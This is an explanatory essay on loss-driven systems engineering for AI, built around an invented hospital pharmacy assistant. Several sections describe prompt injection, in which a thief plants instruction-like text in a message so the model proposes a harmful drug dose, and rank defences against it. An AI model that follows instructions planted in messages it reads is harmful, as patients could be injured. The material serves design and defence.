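# Combining safety, security, resilience and operational risk in the design of AI systems

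## Loss and the disciplines that try to prevent it

Several engineering and management disciplines try to keep systems from doing damage. System safety deals mainly with accidents and security mainly with attacks. Reliability engineers try to keep equipment from breaking down, resilience engineers try to keep a service going when something goes wrong, and operational risk managers estimate what all these problems could cost the organisation. The disciplines grew up in different industries, and each has its own terms, methods and specialists. An AI system can involve all of these disciplines at once, because a single bad output may injure someone, leak a secret or stop a service. Some systems engineers therefore want to coordinate the disciplines around their common concern with loss, a proposal called loss-driven systems engineering.

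### The pharmacy assistant

Take an invented hospital pharmacy (every figure about it is invented too). It uses an assistant with a language model at its centre. The assistant reads prescriptions and the messages that doctors and nurses send, looks up the patient's record and the stock, and proposes a drug order. A pharmacist approves or rejects each proposal, and a machine dispenses whatever the pharmacist has approved. The hospital wants to avoid four losses:

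- L1: a patient comes to harm.
- L2: patient data reach people who have no right to see them.
- L3: the pharmacy cannot dispense.
- L4: someone steals drugs or money.

The model is only one part of an AI system. The assistant also depends on data, such as patient records and the table of permitted doses, and on ordinary software that assembles the text for the model and checks the form of its answers. It has tools, which are functions the model can use to search the stock or file an order. It runs on infrastructure such as the hospital network, the model vendor's servers and the power supply. The pharmacists, prescribers and technicians are also part of the system. *Principles for Trustworthy Design of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hild, McEvilley and Winstead, 2021), a report from the American research organisation MITRE, counts people, data and procedures among the elements of a system, along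 with hardware and software. This matters in the pharmacy because a pharmacist who approves forty proposals in ten minutes at the end of a night shift is not really checking any of them, and work on the model will not fix that.

### The basic terms

An *asset* is anything of value that a system can harm or lose. *INSIGHT* (2020), an issue of the magazine of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), lists many, including human life, data, money, equipment, services and reputation. In the pharmacy, a patient's health and the locked cabinet of opioids are both assets.

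A *loss* is a reduction in an asset's value to the people who care about it, even if the asset itself doesn't disappear. If an outsider copies the medication records, the hospital still has them, but the patients have lost their privacy. Hild and colleagues allow for such cases by counting an undesired change in an asset's condition as a loss.

An *adversity* is anything that can contribute to a loss. The term is deliberately broad, and INCOSE applies it to attacks, honest mistakes, machine faults and shortages of staff or supplies. A flu outbreak that leaves only one pharmacist on duty is an adversity, even though it involves no attack or broken equipment.

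A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. Suppose the dispensing machine holds an approved order for ten times the right dose. Whether the patient is harmed then depends on things outside the pharmacy, such as whether a nurse notices the error. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, points out in *Safety-III* that the wrong medication does not always hurt the patient, but that it sometimes could, which is reason enough to control the hazard.

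A *threat* is a person, group or event that could exploit a weakness and cause a loss, and a *vulnerability* is the weakness. A thief who wants opioids and knows the pharmacy's message address is a threat. The vulnerability is that the model receives its instructions and everybody's messages as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in a message can work as an instruction. Security researchers call planting such a sentence prompt injection. Vulnerabilities can also matter without an attacker. Hild and colleagues define a vulnerability as the inability to withstand an adversity, so a lone server with no backup counts as one.

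In machine learning, "loss" has a different meaning. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a *loss function* measures the errors a model makes on its training data. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters to minimise this function. The function doesn't by itself account for the harm an error could do to a patient, so a wrong digit in the dose of a skin cream can add as much to the loss as a wrong digit in a dose of morphine. Developers can weight some errors more heavily, but even a model with zero loss on its training data may go wrong on inputs it receives after deployment.

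### The shared vocabulary of 2004

Engineers tried to agree on common terms long before anyone spoke of loss-driven engineering. According to *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016), specialists in real-time systems and in secure computing each had their own "lingo" until Jean-Claude Laprie proposed a common model in the early 1990s. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, set out a much fuller version.

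Their umbrella term is *dependability*, the ability to deliver a service that people are justified in trusting. Since every system fails sometimes, they add a working criterion: a dependable system avoids service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Dependability has five attributes:

- availability, or readiness for correct service;
- reliability, or continuity of correct service;
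- safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment;
- integrity, the absence of improper alterations to the system;
- maintainability, the ability to undergo repair and modification.

Security adds confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure. In this scheme, security is a composite of confidentiality, integrity and availability (for authorised actions only), rather than a separate attribute.

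The taxonomy also describes a causal chain from fault to error to failure. Suppose someone mistypes a maximum dose in the pharmacy's table. The wrong entry is a *fault*, which stays dormant until a prescription for that drug arrives. The assistant then computes with the wrong number, and its internal state contains an *error*. If the error reaches the pharmacist's screen as a bad proposal, the assistant has had a *failure*. But for the pharmacy as a whole, the assistant's failure is a fault that comes from one of its parts. If the pharmacist rejects the proposal, the chain stops there and no loss follows.

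Avižienis and colleagues sort faults by eight criteria, including whether a fault is malicious, whether it is deliberate, and whether it arises in development or use. They judge 31 of the 256 possible combinations likely. In their account, an intrusion attempt is a malicious external fault that usually needs an existing vulnerability to do damage, typically a programming mistake made without malice. They compare this to radiation getting into a computer through a gap in its shielding. A successful prompt injection fits this pattern because an attacker supplies the message and exploits a vulnerability that well-meaning developers introduced. An investigator may therefore be right to classify the event as both an accident and an attack.

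Avižienis and colleagues use "threats" for faults, errors and failures of every kind, whereas security specialists usually use the word for a possible attacker or attack.

The scheme covers the pharmacy's losses unevenly. Harm to a patient (L1) falls under safety, disclosure (L2) under confidentiality, and an inability to dispense (L3) under availability. Theft (L4) fits only partly. A forged order violates integrity, but no attribute covers the missing opioids or money, because the attributes mainly describe the system and its service rather than what people stand to lose.

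### The five disciplines

**System safety.** According to *Introduction to System Safety* (NASA's *ASK Magazine*, 2013), rigorous safety engineering mostly dates from the years after the Second World War, when the US Atomic Energy Commission was involved in a public debate about nuclear power. In the same period, the American defence industry also defined an accident broadly as any unplanned event that ends in a loss.

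The scope of safety engineering is still disputed. Hild and colleagues take their definition of safety from a US military standard, which covers death, injury, occupational illness, and damage to equipment, property or the environment. Leveson defines safety as freedom from any losses the stakeholders find unacceptable, which could include all four of the pharmacy's losses. In everyday practice, safety engineers stay closer to the military list. They look for ways that faults, design errors, human mistakes and bad interactions between working parts could put the system into a dangerous state.

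These disciplines usually measure risk, which the National Academies treat as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below what society tolerates in that setting. Many industries also grade the systems they rely on for safety, from level 1, which might include traffic lights, to level 4, which includes an aircraft's electronic flight controls. Machine learning does not fit these standards well. An error rate of 5 percent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, counts as excellent performance in the National Academies report, but critical subsystems need failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is rough because the first rate is per image and the second is usually per hour of operation, and because an error that a pharmacist catches does not cause an accident. Leveson puts little weight on probabilities and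 prefers to ask whether the design keeps each hazard under control.

**Security.** Computer security began as a way of protecting data from unauthorised copying, alteration and destruction. Hild and colleagues describe how it widened into cybersecurity. For a long time specialists concentrated on confidentiality, and only later gave integrity and availability the same attention.

Security specialists today may protect any asset of value, but they focus on losses that someone causes deliberately. They ask who might want to misuse the system and what that person could reach. They lack a good measure of security. Avižienis and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no consensus had emerged on how to measure dependability or security. Security is the harder of the two to measure because an attacker can study the defences and change tactics. The number of past thefts from the pharmacy is a poor guide to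 next year's total if a new method appears. Practitioners make do with severity scores for known weaknesses and the share of trial attacks that succeed.

**Reliability and availability.** Reliability engineering became a separate field in the 1950s, when the US armed forces' electronic equipment kept breaking down. Availability mattered early to telephone companies, and Avižienis and colleagues trace one standard definition of dependability, which centres on availability, to the international telephone organisation.

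In reliability engineering, the asset is the working function of equipment or software, and the usual causes of loss are wear, defects and overload. *A Survey on Formal Verification Approaches for Dependable Systems* (2022) gives the standard definition of reliability as the probability of failure-free operation for a specified time in a specified environment. Engineers calculate reliability from the mean time to failure, and availability from both the mean time to failure and the mean time to repair. *Formal Dependability Modeling and Analysis* (2016) treats availability as a special case of reliability, but a system that fails often and is quickly repaired can have high availability and low reliability.

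Suppose the assistant runs for 500 hours on average before it stops, and technicians need 2 hours on average to bring it back. If stops come at a constant rate, the probability of a 12-hour shift without one is

R(12) = e^(−12/500) ≈ 0.976,

and the availability is

A = 500 / (500 + 2) ≈ 0.996.

Suppose instead that it stops every 5 hours on average and comes back after 72 seconds. Availability is still 99.6 percent, but the chance of an uninterrupted 12-hour shift falls to e^(−12/5), or about 9 percent. If each stop wipes out a half-finished order, the pharmacists will lose work much more often.

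**Resilience.** The word first described materials that spring back into shape. *System Resilience*, an article by Brtis, Jackson and Cureton in an online reference work, dates the term's arrival in systems engineering to about 2006. Two years earlier, Avižienis and colleagues had complained about the "unnecessarily confusing introduction of purportedly 'new' concepts". Resilience may be an example, since one expert claims to have seen well over a hundred definitions of it.

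Brtis and colleagues recommend defining resilience as the ability to provide required capability when facing adversity. The asset is the service that users need, and the cause of its loss can be anything, hostile or accidental, foreseen or not. Engineers ask which functions must continue and how soon the others must return, and they measure how far the service drops and for how long. Some practitioners limit resilience to what a system does after adversity has reached it. Brtis and colleagues also include avoiding adversity, which makes the concept more useful to designers but means that it covers much of the work of safety and security.

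**Operational risk** is a term from banking, where supervisors needed a name for losses caused by neither borrower defaults nor changes in market prices. Basel II, the international banking rules published in 2004, required banks to hold capital against this risk.

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed or inadequate processes, people and systems, or from external events. It covers as wide a range of causes as resilience, including fraud, floods and software faults, but a narrow range of assets. Managers estimate how much money such events could cost the organisation in an average year and in a very bad one. Their estimates include an injury to a patient only through compensation, legal fees and lost income, so they may leave out an injury that costs the hospital nothing. This is a serious limitation in a hospital.

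| Discipline | Assets | Causes | Usual question | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System safety | People, property, environment; on broad definitions, anything stakeholders value | Faults, design errors, human mistakes, bad interactions | How could the system reach a dangerous state? | Frequency and severity of harm |
| Security | Anything worth attacking, historically data | Deliberate human action | Who could misuse the system, and what could they reach? | No agreed unit; severity scores, success rate of trial attacks |
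| Reliability and availability | The function of equipment or software | Wear, defects, overload | How long will it run, and how long does repair take? | Probability of failure-free operation; share of time in working order |
| Resilience | The service that users need | Any adversity, including unforeseen ones | What must continue, and how soon must the rest return? | Depth and length of the drop in service |
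| Operational risk | The organisation's money | Failed processes, people and systems; external events | What could this cost in a year? | Average and extreme yearly loss |

### Cases that strain the definitions

A reliable system can be unsafe. Leveson gives the example of a gun that works equally reliably wherever it is fired. Firing it in an empty desert, pointed away from the person holding it, is safe, but firing it in a crowded shopping mall is not. The same can happen with the pharmacy assistant. Suppose the hospital starts buying a children's syrup at double the old strength, and nobody updates the assistant's conversion table. The assistant keeps running without interruption and each answer matches its written specification, but every order for the syrup is for twice the right dose.

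Leveson concludes that safety depends on context while reliability does not. This slightly overstates the difference, because the standard definition of reliability refers to a specified environment, and new stock is arguably a new environment. Avižienis and colleagues also judge failure by what the system is for, and treat a specification that misdescribes that purpose as faulty. By their account, the assistant began to fail on the day the new syrup arrived, however well it did on its tests. But the gun in the mall was still reliable and unsafe, because it did exactly what a gun is for. Reliability concerns whether a function continues, and safety concerns what happens to people as a result, so high reliability figures for the assistant cannot replace an analysis of its hazards.

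An assistant that the pharmacy has switched off cannot propose a wrong dose, but it is also useless. Avižienis and colleagues note that availability and safety can conflict. Designers of many machines resolve this conflict by making the machine stop when continuing might be unsafe. A train that stops at a failed signal is late, but its passengers are unhurt. In a hospital, however, stopping can itself harm patients. A patient with a blood infection needs antibiotics within hours, and if the pharmacists have no quick way to dispense by hand, halting the assistant turns L3 into L1. "Off" is therefore a safe state if the system boundary is drawn around the assistant alone, but it may not be if the boundary includes the hospital.

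A secure system can fail by accident, for example, if an authorised pharmacist imports a dose table in which micrograms have become milligrams. Every password and access rule has worked, but the permitted doses are now a thousand times too high. Avižienis and colleagues define security as the absence of unauthorised access to, or handling of, the system's state. By their definitions, the system is still secure but has lost integrity, because integrity rules out improper changes as well as unauthorised ones. Hild and colleagues define security more broadly, taking the whole military definition of safety and adding damage to data, information and capability, whatever the cause. Under their definition, the bad import would be both a security problem and a safety problem.

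The definitions differ most clearly on unintended disclosures. Suppose a hospital clerk accidentally sends a list of patients and their drugs to a supplier instead of a ward. *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité* (2010) uses intent to harm to distinguish security from safety, both of which French calls *sécurité*. The clerk intended no harm, so by that test the disclosure is a safety event. The military definition of safety excludes it because it injured nobody and damaged no property. Avižienis and colleagues would call it a breach of confidentiality and therefore of security, as would Hild and colleagues, who note that a compromise can happen without intent. Operational risk managers would record it regardless of intent, provided it cost the hospital money.

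## How the disciplines are kept apart in practice

Most organisations would send the clerk's misdirected list to whichever department handles such cases, without consulting a definition, and that department would apply its own standards and methods. Safety and security specialists often work in different departments, follow different standards and compete for different budgets. Most of the evidence for this comes from factories and vehicles, and it covers safety and security much more than resilience or operational risk.

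### Standards and certificates

A carmaker follows ISO 26262, an international standard first published in 2011, to show that its electronic brakes are safe, and ISO/SAE 21434 to show that it has protected the same electronics against hackers. According to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022), work on the security standard began in 2016, and the 2018 revision of the safety standard covers cybersecurity only where the two subjects meet. Automated driving adds a third standard, ISO 21448, so a single camera can need three sets of documents. ISO 21448 covers cars that behave dangerously even though nothing has broken, for example because the designers of a camera system did not consider a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

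The people who write these standards know about the problem. Schmittner, Ma and colleagues, at the Austrian research institute AIT, describe an annex that sets out points at which safety and security engineers should talk to each other. Industrial control has a similar pair of standards, IEC 61508 for safety and IEC 62443 for security, along with a technical report that recommends coordinating the two throughout a product's life. Tahara, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicts Between PSIRT and Safety Teams*, object that the technical report doesn't adequately explain how. (A PSIRT is a product security incident response team.)

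The standards are also at different stages of development. A transport panel of the IET, a British engineering institution, finds that functional safety is well supported by standards in every transport industry, while engineering for security lags behind. According to *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations* (2024), research on joint safety and security engineering has also concentrated on safety and treated security mostly as an input to it, although companies have to produce evidence for both.

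Certification can lead companies to separate safety from security within the product itself. Safety certification requires a system to stay unchanged, but security requires frequent updates. One company surveyed by Hollerer, Kastner and Sauter (2021) in *Safety und Security* therefore certifies only a component's core safety functions and regularly updates its external interfaces.

### Late chapters and borrowed specialists

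General guides to systems engineering are supposed to bring the specialists together. David Endler, a consultant, examined how well they do this in a 2020 issue of INCOSE's magazine. ISO 15288, the main process standard, refers readers to another standard for functional safety, leaves out reliability, availability and maintainability, and covers specialist engineering in an appendix. INCOSE's own handbook describes the main technical processes in chapter 4 and the loss disciplines in chapter 10. An online reference work puts the loss disciplines in Part 6, under "Related Disciplines". Mechanical and electrical engineers told Endler that the process descriptions helped them in their own fields, but he thinks these engineers easily overlook the rest of the guidance.

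Standards written for loss specialists do better. An aircraft safety standard, for example, maps each step of the safety assessment onto a step in the aircraft's development. But each standard covers only its own discipline, so it is little help to an engineer who has to combine several. Some disciplines have already partly merged. Reliability, availability and maintainability are often grouped under the acronym RAM.

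Endler also notes that a mechanical engineer usually belongs to one project, whereas a safety or reliability specialist may serve several subsystems or even several projects, and so has weaker ties to each team. As a result, projects may consider losses too late. In the same issue, John Brtis and Michael McEvilley explain that requirements for managing loss can sharply limit which architectures are acceptable, so engineers need to settle those requirements before choosing an architecture.

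The pharmacy assistant could run into this problem (all the figures here are invented). In March a medication safety pharmacist, who also covers four other projects, tests the assistant on 2,000 old prescriptions and finds 6 wrong doses. She records the approving pharmacist as the safeguard. The hospital's security officer arrives in September, when the message system is already connected to the model. He checks who can read patient data and rates the message inbox as a low risk because nobody can use it to read a record. Neither considers a forged message that makes the model propose a wrong dose, because she tested only genuine prescriptions and he was looking for leaks. The hospital's risk manager receives two reassuring reports and has no reason to suspect a gap between them. When the project started in January, the developers could have kept outside messages away from the ordering function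 with a week's work, but by September the change requires a new contract with the vendor.

Another contributor to the INCOSE issue, Scott Jackson, blames *siloism*, the reluctance of people on a project to share information with specialists in other fields. His article doesn't cover the root cause of this reluctance, and he doesn't think the loss disciplines are more prone to it than other project teams. He proposes putting the specialists into joint teams. Siloism can't be the whole explanation, because nobody in the pharmacy withheld anything. Neither the safety pharmacist nor the security officer knew what the other needed. This is closer to Endler's diagnosis that the fundamental cause of the difficulties he met was always a lack of understanding.

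Both accounts rest on professional experience. Endler draws on several industrial projects and interviews, but doesn't say how many people he interviewed, and Jackson presents no data. Dove, Humes and colleagues (2024) also rely on professional experience in *Toward an Anti-Security Security Primer for Systems Engineers*. They argue that systems engineers traditionally treat security as something a project needs to pass its approvals, and that a typical systems engineering team "doesn't have, won't become, and can't reasonably get embedded security expertise". Endler, Jackson and Dove are all active in INCOSE and want the profession to change, so they had reason to notice the failures.

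### What surveys and interviews have found

Tahara and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. In January 2025 they questioned seven people who worked on safety or security at five large Japanese suppliers of networked industrial products. Most gave online interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, during which the interviewer took notes but made no recording. One only filled in a questionnaire.

Many of the companies analysed safety from the early planning stage, but tended to leave security until they had decided what the product should do. Some assessed safety and security risks separately. One company had a policy of analysing threats from the planning stage, but cooperation in daily work was still insufficient. A security team leader described safety and security as "different religions", one of them a century old. He also had no money to investigate vulnerabilities.

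Most of the interviewees knew almost nobody who could mediate between the two fields. According to the same team leader, experts are 100 percent one or the other, never 60:40. That may be an exaggeration, since two of the seven interviewees had spent at least ten years in safety and at least two in security. But none of the companies seems to have had a programme that trained staff from each field in the other. One taught product security to its quality department but rarely taught safety to security staff.

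Several interviewees said that safety and security teams seldom clashed. This could mean that they worked well together, but Tahara and colleagues suggest that teams that assess risks separately may never discover that their requirements conflict, and that security staff find it hard to argue once somebody has raised a danger to life. They also suspect that some companies have had few security requirements so far, and that open conflict will increase as new EU rules on the security of digital products add more.

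The results were more mixed in the Austrian survey by Hollerer and colleagues, in which six companies answered 70 questions about their industrial systems. All of them analysed risks, but some looked only at IT security, while others examined safety and security together. Of the respondents, 78 percent had carried out acceptance tests and a risk analysis covering both, and the rest planned to.

This is the best evidence against a strict separation, but it is weaker than it looks. The percentages seem to be based on nine answers, probably because one company makes, integrates and operates equipment and another integrates and operates it, so the six companies fill nine roles. If so, 78 percent means seven answers. The published summary also doesn't make clear whether safety and security specialists did the analysis together or each did a part. Hollerer and colleagues report that two thirds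 of the safety incidents involved cybersecurity, but only a third of the respondents had had a safety incident.

Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018), in *Safety Practice and its Practitioners*, surveyed 124 people who work on safety-critical systems, recruiting them through online safety forums and personal contacts. In earlier research, they had seen from four years of questions and answers on safety practitioners' online channels that people lacked a standard way to integrate safety work with security work. They had also reviewed more than 370 incident and accident reports from aviation, cars and rail, and found no IT security problem in any of them. Attacks may have played no part in those accidents, but the reports generally said little about subtle causes, and investigators are unlikely to find an attack if they don't look for one.

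The 2018 survey suggests that safety decisions depend mainly on expert opinion and the memory of earlier projects. If so, the separation could sustain itself, because a safety engineer whose earlier projects never involved an attack has little experience to draw on when assessing one.

*Using Process Models to understand Security Standards* (2021) also gives some support to Endler's point about staffing. It describes industrial projects at Siemens in which development teams work directly with security experts, but the experts join on demand. None of these studies used a random sample, and the most detailed ones concern industrial control. They make it plausible that separation is common and that security usually comes second, but they don't show how common separation is or how many losses it causes.

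Training is probably one reason the division lasts. Control's *A cultural chasm*, a trade press article, points out that most computer science degrees don't require an introductory engineering course and most engineering degrees don't require one in cybersecurity. Graduates then go to different conferences. The two fields also need different methods, so some specialisation is unavoidable, but whether today's degree of separation is justified is part of the debate about integration.

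### The division in AI

Guidance on AI divides the subject in similar ways. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, including "safe" and "secure and resilient". It defines these terms much as the older disciplines do. If a thief's message makes the pharmacy assistant propose a tenfold dose, the cause belongs under "secure" and the injury under "safe". The institute warns that dealing with the characteristics individually will not make a system trustworthy. However, the framework is voluntary, and each organisation decides who should deal with them together.

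The EU's AI Act (2024) divides the subject differently, covering faults and attacks in one article and the harm they could cause in another. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk AI system must run a continuous process for managing foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to faults and to outsiders who try to manipulate the system. Article 9 connects the two by requiring providers to consider how the Act's requirements interact. A company could meet both articles through one joint process, or by giving Article 9 to its product safety department and Article 15 to its IT department and comparing the results at the end.

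These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to other EU safety laws. The National Law Review (2026) reports both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Engineering advice can also keep the disciplines apart. The National Academies base their account of machine learning in critical systems on functional safety. They list steps from hazard analysis, which looks for failures of the system or its components and the causes of those failures, to certification. They discuss attacks separately, largely as a weakness of the models. On RobustBench, a standard test of image recognition under attack, developers had not raised accuracy much above 70 percent. An engineer could include an attack as one cause of a hazard,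 but the listed steps don't specifically require it.

AI developers also divide the work among teams. When OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, its staff members included separate heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Preparedness staff assess dangerous capabilities, and safety systems staff work on the behaviour and abuse of models in use. Alignment researchers try to make models act as people intend, while the security team protects the company's own systems, including the numerical parameters of its models. The committee brought these fields together at board level. AI companies reorganise often, so this example from one developer may not match its teams today.

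Two of those four jobs involve malicious people but don't have "security" in their names. At AI companies, "safety" often includes preventing misuse. Most industries would treat someone who deliberately abuses a product, such as a user who tries to get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, as a security problem. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework instead groups safeguards against malicious users with safeguards against a model that pursues the wrong goals, and lists security controls separately.

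Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), borrows a distinction from the assurance researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety concerns harm that a system may do to its surroundings and security concerns harm that the surroundings may do to the system. The nerve agent case is a safety problem by this test because the harm goes outwards, even though the user is malicious. Many security specialists classify by intent instead, which makes it a security problem. The thief's message to the pharmacy is both a security and a safety problem by the first test, since the harm goes into the assistant and then out to the patient.

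Because of these differences, a team's name is a poor guide to its expertise. An "AI safety" team may know a lot about malicious users but very little about the hazard analysis an aircraft engineer would expect. A hospital that buys a model from a developer with a large safety team still has to find out what that team examined.

The boundary between safety and security can also move without much change in the subject. Zhao notes that the British government founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, stressing national security and criminal misuse. Zhao takes the renaming as a sign that the two words are not interchangeable, but it may equally show that preventing misuse can be called either safety or security.

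How often AI safety and AI security researchers work together is unclear. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) is the closest measurement. It maps co-authorship among 4,564 researchers who had each written more than one paper, but it compares safety with ethics. The same method could be useful for studying safety and security. Co-authorship is stronger evidence of collaboration than citation, since an author can cite a paper without taking up its ideas.

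### One word for two subjects

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either safety or security, so Chinese can be used to test whether the separation comes only from English having two words. If it does, the separation should be weaker in languages that use one word for both. Zhao, of Wuhan University, proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* (安保), a word familiar from guarding and policing, for security.

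The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, but China has separate standards for the two. One standard covers the functional safety of electronic systems and another covers that of road vehicles, while others cover the protection of networks, personal data and vehicle gateways. The official names add a qualifier, as in "functional *anquan*" and "network *anquan*". The German word *Sicherheit* can also mean both, so Hollerer and colleagues borrow the English words "safety" and "security" to keep the subjects apart. The companies they surveyed differed widely in whether they examined safety and security together.

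The separation therefore goes beyond terminology, although the Chinese case is weaker evidence than it first appears. Several of the Chinese safety standards correspond to international ones, so China may have imported the division along with the standards. Zhao's article is also an argument about terminology and contains no observations of how Chinese engineers work. They might cooperate either more or less closely than their standards suggest.

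Zhao believes that the shared word *anquan* makes cooperation harder. Suppose a developer claims to have dealt with every known hazard of a self-driving car, but an attacker could bypass the signature check on software updates and change how the car perceives obstacles. The attack would invalidate the safety claim. But if the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and never request an analysis of possible attackers or evidence that the signature check works.

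## Loss as the common concept

Engineers who use loss-driven systems engineering start with what people could lose, look for everything that could contribute to each loss, and then choose specialists to deal with the causes. They don't have to decide first where safety ends and security begins. For the self-driving car, they would start with a collision and list both a faulty camera and a weak signature check as possible causes, whether the review documents called them safety or security problems.

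### Origins at MITRE and INCOSE

*The Value of Loss-Driven Systems Engineering (LDSE)* (Brtis and Cureton, 2022) traces the idea to MITRE, where engineers in 2017 and 2018 were trying to improve a customer's methods for resilience, security and safety. Around the same time, INCOSE's working groups on resilience and security were looking into how their subjects overlapped. John Brtis and Michael McEvilley, both of MITRE, led these efforts.

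McEvilley made a similar argument in a defence project. The US Department of Defense wanted weapons that could withstand cyberattacks. In *Leveraging System Safety to Improve System Security*, Reed and McEvilley (2018) suggested borrowing from system safety, which had mature methods and an established place in systems engineering. They argued that safety and security both try to prevent, control and limit loss.

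Reed and McEvilley also described *loss scenarios*, the combinations of causes and conditions that lead to a loss in a particular system and setting. Following NASA, they distinguished known scenarios from unknown and underappreciated ones. An underappreciated scenario is one that engineers have identified but consider less likely or less harmful than it is. For example, a hospital might plan for ten-minute power cuts and then have one that lasts six hours. Engineers can apply proven solutions to known scenarios. For unknown and underappreciated scenarios, Reed and McEvilley recommended building in margins.

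INCOSE members then held an exploratory meeting in 2018 or 2019 (accounts differ) and decided to devote an issue of the magazine *INSIGHT* to the subject. It came out in December 2020. In his introduction, Brtis defines loss-driven systems engineering as "the value adding unification" of the specialties that address potential losses. This definition assumes a benefit that had not yet been demonstrated. SEBoK's *Loss-Driven Systems Engineering (glossary)* (2025), an entry in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, more neutrally describes a process that deals with resilience, safety, security and similar qualities together.

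### Pooling what each discipline considers

Most systems engineering is capability-driven, meaning that engineers start from what a system should do. Brtis and McEvilley want them to give equal attention to the losses it could cause people. Brtis and McEvilley first tried to define exactly how safety, security and resilience differ, but they gave up because specialists disagreed so much about definitions, scope and methods.

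Brtis and McEvilley concluded that they didn't need definitions to separate safety, security and resilience, because a systems engineer has to meet all the objectives anyway, whichever heading they come under. In the case of the clerk's misdirected list, the hospital would record that patients lost their privacy through an honest mistake, and look for ways to stop it happening again. It would still have to decide who does that work, and the definitions did help with that.

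Brtis and McEvilley describe the scope of each discipline by five attributes:

- **Assets.** The list runs from human life to an advantage over competitors, and most disciplines concentrate on part of it.
- **Losses.** An asset can suffer destruction, damage, theft or disclosure. Its owner can also lose control of it, or lose the use of it for a while.
- **Adversities.** Some disciplines consider only malicious people outside the system. Others include honest mistakes, machine faults, shortages, and side effects of parts that work as designed.
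- **Coping techniques.** These are choices in architecture, design or operation that deal with a possible loss, such as backup equipment, monitoring or several layers of defence.
- **Aspects of the system and its environment.** One specialist may look only at information technology, another at a single component, and a third at a whole network of systems.

The next step is to pool the entries under each attribute, so that engineers consider every discipline's assets against every discipline's adversities. This can reveal more than reading the specialists' reports side by side. Suppose, to simplify, that the pharmacy's safety specialist considers one asset, patients' health, and one kind of adversity, accidents, while the security specialist considers two assets, data and drugs, and one kind of adversity, attacks. Together they cover three of the six possible combinations. The missing ones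 are an attack that harms a patient, an accidental disclosure of data and an accidental loss of drugs. The forged message in the previous section, which neither specialist considered, is an example of the first.

In general, if discipline *i* considers the assets Aᵢ and the adversities Vᵢ, then separate work covers

(A₁ × V₁) ∪ (A₂ × V₂) ∪ …

and pooled work covers

(A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ …) × (V₁ ∪ V₂ ∪ …).

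The pooled set always contains everything in the separate one and usually contains more.

The drawback is that the list of combinations grows quickly. Brtis and McEvilley name 12 groups of assets, 10 groups of losses and 17 groups of adversities, which makes 2,040 combinations before counting coping techniques. Many are absurd, such as the theft of the surrounding air, but someone still has to sort them. Brtis and McEvilley advise engineers to follow the stakeholders' priorities but give no procedure for ranking the remaining combinations. Their groups also overlap. For instance, they count hazards and vulnerabilities as adversities, so an engineer who follows their list literally could enter one problem three times.

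They want to keep each discipline's valuable methods, so they don't want to merge the disciplines completely. If a project can't manage the full approach, they ask that its specialists at least find a way to work together.

### Prevent, limit, recover

Coping techniques aim to prevent a loss, limit its extent or recover from it. Hild and colleagues reduce these three aims to two by treating recovery as a way of limiting loss, since restoring an asset sooner reduces the loss. They also count some delays as prevention. For example, if a fault in the assistant holds up a routine vitamin order until the next morning, nobody has lost anything that matters.

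An organization can limit how far a loss spreads, how long it lasts, how much of a service it takes away or how much data it affects. Sometimes limiting one loss means accepting another. For example, a pharmacy that disconnects from the network during a data theft protects the records that haven't been stolen but loses quick access to them.

Hild and colleagues recommend focusing more on effects than on causes, because nobody can know every adversity in advance. They still want a balance between the two, and they want engineers to check the quality of information about attackers before relying on it.

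For choosing between measures, they adapt a ranking from the US military's safety standard. Under the standard, designers should first try to eliminate a hazard and use weaker measures only if they can't. Hild and colleagues apply the same order to vulnerabilities and to *susceptibility*, the inability to avoid an adversity. For a planted sentence in a message to the pharmacy, the options would run from most to least effective:

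1. Keep outside messages away from the model altogether.
2. Change the design so that the model can propose only drugs the patient already takes.
3. Add a device that refuses any dose above a fixed limit.
4. Warn the pharmacist when a message contains something that looks like an instruction.
5. Train the pharmacists to look for such messages.

The order is useful because training and warnings, which come last in it, are often the easiest measures to add to a finished system. A hospital that doesn't consider planted messages until after installation may have little choice but to start with training and warnings.

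### Changes at each stage of a project

Brtis and McEvilley propose additions to six of the standard systems engineering processes, most of which come early in a project. They developed these proposals from their 2019 study of how to bring resilience into the standard processes, so the additions may fit resilience better than the other disciplines.

**Mission analysis** normally establishes what problem the system should solve. Brtis and McEvilley say engineers should also identify the adversities under which it must keep working, and how much loss is acceptable. The hospital might decide that the pharmacy, which normally fills 120 orders an hour, must still fill 40 urgent ones an hour during a network failure of up to six hours. (All pharmacy figures in this section are invented.) The hospital can then reject any type of assistant that cannot meet this condition.

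Stakeholder requirements come from the people who will use the system or depend on it. The group should include people who understand what could go wrong, such as a night nurse who knows how often messages arrive garbled. Engineers should ask them which reduced ways of working would still be useful, and write scenarios in which losses could occur as well as ones in which everything goes well.

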